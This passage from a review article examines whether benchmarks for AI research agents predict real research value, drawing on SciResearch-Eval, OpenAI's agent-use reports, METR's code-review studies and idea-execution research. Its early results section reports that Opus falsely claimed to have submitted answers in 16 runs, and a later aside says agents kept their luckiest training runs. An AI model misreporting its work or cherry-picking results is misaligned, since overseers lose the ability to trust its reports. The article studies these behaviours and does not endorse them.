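| Astra, maximum | 100% | 19,200 | $3.10 |

At the extra-high setting, Opus's interval score was 28 times better than at its default setting and not detectably different from Astra's score at Astra's default. To reach that score, Opus wrote 14 times as many tokens as Astra but cost only about 50% more. Most of Astra's cost was a charge for storing the conversation. Some platforms don't charge for this, so token counts are the fairer comparison.

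Opus also reached the right answers in a different way. Even at maximum effort, it tried an experiment with gentle heating in only 18% of runs. Instead, it mostly worked out which of its existing data to trust and gave honest ranges for the remaining error.

The slight drop at the maximum setting comes mainly from a limit on the total text an agent could read in one run. In 33 of 198 runs, Opus reached the limit and never submitted an answer, though in 16 of those it said it had submitted one. Doubling the limit raised the figure on missing physics to 99%.

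More reasoning didn't help every model. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default but got only 38% of its ranges right. Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse Glimmer did not detectably improve their scores at higher reasoning settings, although Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer hardly reasoned for longer at those settings.

An extra $1.40 per measurement is trivial for a laboratory, and saving it by using the default setting is a false economy, because nothing in Opus's answers shows which ones are wrong. An evaluator who tested Opus only at its default setting would also have wrongly concluded that it couldn't do this task.

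### One problem studied in depth

Weston and colleagues deliberately chose a single problem. They know the exact truth and the exact flaw in every task, so they can trace a failure to its cause, change one thing and run the task again. TwinLab-Bench covers far more science, but most of its tasks have only one run per model, and real laboratory records rarely include a true value to compare with. All of SciResearch-Eval's experiments, including those on hints and reasoning settings, cost only about $3,000 in total.

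The drawback is that thousands of runs on heated plates provide direct evidence only about heated plates. Weston and colleagues argue that recognising a wrong model and choosing measurements to work around its errors is a general skill. Their own results give some reason for doubt, because Opus could apply Astra's strategy to one missing effect but not to another on the same plate. The ranking of models also differs across benchmarks. Astra is far ahead of Opus here at default settings, but Reilly and colleagues found them almost exactly level on decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and Opus leads on TwinLab-Bench.

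Overconfidence seems to be general, at least in slightly older models. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of a silver shortage. The best model's ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that small models' 99% ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time on rough estimation questions. Neither test involved experiments, so the results support the finding about stated ranges but not the one about experimental design.

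The correct answer is also debatable for one of the four missing effects, the change in conductivity with temperature. The benchmark accepts only the room-temperature value, but Weston and colleagues acknowledge that an average over the temperatures in the experiment would be defensible. Some of Opus's misses may be averages of this kind. This can't explain its failures on side losses, where it did worst.

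Weston and colleagues collected no human baseline. They have released an interface for people to attempt the tasks, though it shows graphs where agents see summaries of the data. Scientists are not well calibrated either. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) compared 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a normal distribution, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than two standard uncertainties about 5% of the time. The actual rates were 16% in nuclear and particle physics, 18% in medicine and 35% in comparisons between laboratories. These rates can't be converted directly into a benchmark score, but they make it unlikely that a typical scientist would reach 95%.

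A specialist in thermal measurement might still do very well, because the hidden flaws are the classic pitfalls of the method. Real laboratories also have flaws that nobody has listed. Bailey describes how physicists at the LEP collider, near Geneva, measured the mass of the Z boson for five years before discovering that electric current leaking from a local railway was disturbing their magnets.

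## Do the scores predict useful research?

Every benchmark gives direct evidence only about its own tasks, but a laboratory that is thinking of using an agent wants to know how the agent would do on the laboratory's own problems. A benchmark score is a good proxy for that if three conditions hold:

- Coverage: the tasks include the main activities of real research.
- Ranking: agents that score higher would also do better research.
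- Transfer: when a new version of an agent scores higher, its research gets better too.

A test can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A vocabulary test covers only a small part of reading, but it may rank schoolchildren by reading ability quite well, because children who read a lot know more words. Drilling pupils on the word list raises their scores without improving their reading.

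Checking coverage requires only a list of what researchers do. Checking ranking and transfer is harder because the scores must be compared with a measure of real research. None of the benchmarks from MLAgentBench to SciResearch-Eval includes such a comparison, so ranking and transfer remain assumptions. The best evidence comes from studies of related tasks, such as fixing software.

One could test the rankings directly by giving eight agents the same real projects and having experts rank the results. With only eight agents, the correlation between the experts' ranking and a benchmark's would have to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and newer agents would probably be out before the projects ended. The existing benchmarks can't all match the experts' ranking for a given kind of research, because they rank agents differently. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Opus 5.5 on *Into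 the Unknown*, while Opus was well ahead on TwinLab-Bench and FrontierCS 2.

### Which parts of the job the benchmarks cover

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its tasks are too broad for tracking AI research. The first listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks, grouped into six phases, for companies that develop leading AI models. The table compares these phases with the tasks agents do in the benchmarks.

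| Phase | What it includes | What benchmarks test |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Very little. MLR-Bench agents choose a question within a given theme |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | InnovationEval and MLRC-Bench require a new method |
| Build | Code and datasets | Nearly every machine-learning benchmark |
| Run | Training runs, hardware, serving models to users | Mostly short runs on a computer that someone else maintains |
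| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models | SciResearch-Eval, TwinLab-Bench and ResearchClawBench, mostly outside machine learning |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | MLR-Bench and *Into the Unknown* grade a finished paper |

The usual machine-learning benchmarks, such as MLE-bench and AutoLab, mainly test building, with some design and short runs. A benchmark that includes a phase of research may test only a small part of it. For example, running experiments at a large AI company also involves keeping a big cluster of processors working and rescuing a training run that has gone wrong. Epoch AI's example of what benchmarks miss is coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

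Epoch AI also rated each task by how far current AI automates it, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Epoch AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but a company can apply a similar scale to its own work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" is roughly equivalent to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind this estimate.

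University scientists use AI for rather different things. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A benchmark that scores only a final program gives no direct credit for either. The sample includes only scientists who signed up for a chatbot, and their messages show where they find it useful, which may not be where they spend most of their time.

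The kind of feedback agents get also affects coverage. Abdelmoneum and colleagues argue that academic research gives weaker and later feedback than machine-learning tuning, which makes it hard to know when to stop. Early versions of their system often kept going long after the main results were in place, which wasted money and sometimes made the paper worse.

On AutoLab, by contrast, many agents stopped too early, and persistent ones scored higher. Training an agent to persist could therefore raise its AutoLab score but also make it over-edit theory papers. Nobody has tested this, but a benchmark with fast feedback can't detect that kind of failure to transfer.

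### What agents do inside OpenAI

Records of real work avoid the problem of coverage, because the tasks are whatever researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time) for every workday of human labour.

Running time is a poor measure of output. On *Into the Unknown*, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have logged about 15 times as many agent-workdays per paper as GPT-6 Astra, but its papers were much worse.

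OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed, using an AI classifier to look for the outcome of each task. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention, so many of those successes were joint work.

These figures leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. That is reasonable, since the classifier could not have labeled them reliably, but open-ended research probably produces more such tasks than debugging does. The success rates therefore mostly cover work with a checkable result, as most benchmark scores do.

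High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that the agents wrote. This is limited evidence that they made few of the decisions, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so its agents do seem to make few of the decisions.

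OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, updated these measurements. The table gives its estimates, as reported by The Rundown AI, of how often agents completed delegated tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, and that researchers may also have changed what they asked agents to do. The second change could seriously distort the comparison. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, and never improve. If routine tasks grow from 26% of requests in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate still rises from 23% to 46%.

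The rates could also understate the improvement. OpenAI's September report says researchers were delegating more high-level work as the year went on, and those tasks may have been harder. To separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks, OpenAI could give its March agents a sample of the October tasks.

Success also varied a great deal with the kind of work, even within AI research at the same company. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. A benchmark containing only one of these kinds of task would give a misleading picture of how well agents do the other.

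### Why activity is not progress

The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also rose, reaching a record in August. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had grown too, and that such counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Researchers who can launch an experiment by writing one sentence may run unnecessary ones.

Even real time savings can have a small effect on the whole. If agents make a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

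speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, from computer design. If agents made 80% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole would go 4.8 times as fast. If they did the same for only half of the work, the whole would go just under twice as fast. Choosing projects and judging results, which benchmarks cover least, would then take up nearly all of the remaining time.

OpenAI's staff clearly still find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though the choice was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents can evidently be very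 useful to people with good judgment about what to work on, even if the agents lack that judgment themselves.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Reviewers can rate an idea in minutes, but carrying it out takes far longer, so ratings of ideas are a tempting proxy for the quality of the resulting research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si et al., 2025) tested whether those ratings predict how reviewers score the finished projects. In the study, 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, written by either another expert or a language model, and reviewers then scored the results. Random assignment matters because experts who chose for themselves might have worked harder on ideas they liked.

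The table shows how the average ratings changed between the idea and the finished project, using figures from *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| Rating | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

After the ideas were tried, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. Beforehand, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. That last difference was not statistically significant, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

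The AI ideas' ratings may have fallen more than the human ideas' once the projects were finished because of how the AI ideas were produced. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to find the best. If the tournament favoured ideas that sounded good, it would have picked the ones most likely to disappoint, much as agents on InnovationEval kept their luckiest training runs. Reviewers also judge finished projects more strictly because they can see the results, but they applied the same standard to the human ideas, whose ratings hardly moved except on the overall score.

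Ratings of ideas failed a direct test of ranking. This result matters for MLR-Bench, where model judges gave high marks to ideas and proposals that nobody had tried yet. The study included only 43 projects, and its AI ideas came from older models, so ideas from current models might hold up better. It did not cover benchmarks that score a measured result.

An agent can also propose a good research direction and then fail to pursue it, which a rating of its proposals would not detect. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses the six-day study in which agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers. The expert reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped those directions because of tests on poor or synthetic data. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within the first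 day, and each run ended with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

### Code that passes its tests and code that people would use

The closest check on automatic scores comes from software. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real requests for changes to two open-source projects. In 38% of attempts, it passed tests that the projects' developers had written and that it could not see.

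METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions to see whether the projects could add them to the official code without further work. None was ready. Four had passed every test but had problems such as missing documentation or too few tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for a whole task, so the agent still seems to have done most of the work on these four. The estimate is rough, and both projects have unusually high standards.

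A follow-up by METR (2026) is larger and better designed. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of software repairs. The projects had already accepted all 47 human-written changes, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

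Even on this more generous scale, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets to revise. METR also stresses that better prompting might fix many of the problems.

The study also gives some evidence on ranking and transfer. GPT-5 wrote considerably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards, which the automatic score doesn't measure. Claude Opus 4 had a higher automatic score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet because more of its changes passed the tests, but hardly more were good enough to merge, since many of the additional passing changes were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next model in the comparison, improved mainly in code quality.

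Over the whole period, approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). METR treats this as weak evidence that the gap was growing, though the second figure provides almost no evidence.

AutoLab's verifier doesn't check whether a colleague could maintain an agent's program either. That matters to a researcher who will build on the program for years, but not to one who will run it once and throw it away.

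### Novices with AI help in a real laboratory

For laboratory science, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) comes closest to testing transfer. In this randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

A randomised trial is a strong design, and this one measured physical work instead of answers to questions. Its result is a reason not to assume that a model's knowledge of biology will lead to successful experiments by the people it advises. But finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a useful effect. If the novices were divided evenly, the true difference would have had to be up to about 23 percentage points, depending on how common success was, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

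The trial provides much less evidence about agents. It tested people who had help, and a novice may ask the wrong question, misunderstand a good answer or handle the lab work clumsily. An experienced biologist would have fewer of these problems, and a robot would have different ones. The models are also well over a year old.

Autonomous Science Bench and TwinLab-Bench return results as if skilled staff had carried out every experiment. A good score may therefore predict how well an agent would direct an expert laboratory, but not how much it would help a beginner.

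### When machine learning is the target

Much of the criticism of machine-learning benchmarks is about using them as a stand-in for other sciences, as MLAgentBench did. That criticism doesn't apply to the question of whether AI can automate AI research, because training better models is part of that research. The agents' failure to match a published technique on InnovationEval is therefore direct evidence on the question, though only from one paper. High scores on the machine-learning problems in REE are also stronger evidence about automating AI research than about automating chemistry.

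The benchmarks also leave out most of the decision-making and the work on very large systems. How much this matters depends on how much AI progress comes from work with checkable results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to bring rapid gains on narrow goals such as efficiency, but they don't think improvement on checkable tasks alone will lead to explosive progress. They acknowledge that they are known for this view, and their own evidence consists of two papers. But much of what makes models better can be measured, such as a lower error or a cheaper training run. If agents can find enough such improvements, their poor judgment about open-ended questions may not hold them back much.

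The other good defence of benchmark scores is that they can track relative improvement reliably even when the scores themselves are misleading. Suppose an agent's success rate on real tasks is always half its benchmark score. If the score rises from 40% to 60%, real success rises from 20% to 30%, so both grow by half.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on such a trend. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and studied an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. So progress has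 very probably sped up, but it is unclear by how much.

METR limits this conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it may not apply to more complex work. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to establish than the trend itself, because people and computing power also contribute. In a July note, METR (2026) adds that such trends lag behind events, because an improvement appears in the scores only once it is in a finished model.

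A trend in scores is reliable only as long as the gap between scores and real work stays about the same. The gap will grow if developers train their models for the benchmark or the answers leak into the training data, and scores stop being informative near the maximum. Evaluators need to use the same tasks, harness and budget each time, but that doesn't prevent these problems. They can check whether the gap has changed by comparing scores with expert judgment as new models come out. METR's study of code did this for models released up to September 2025, though with only four reviewers, and a similar panel of scientists could do it for research.
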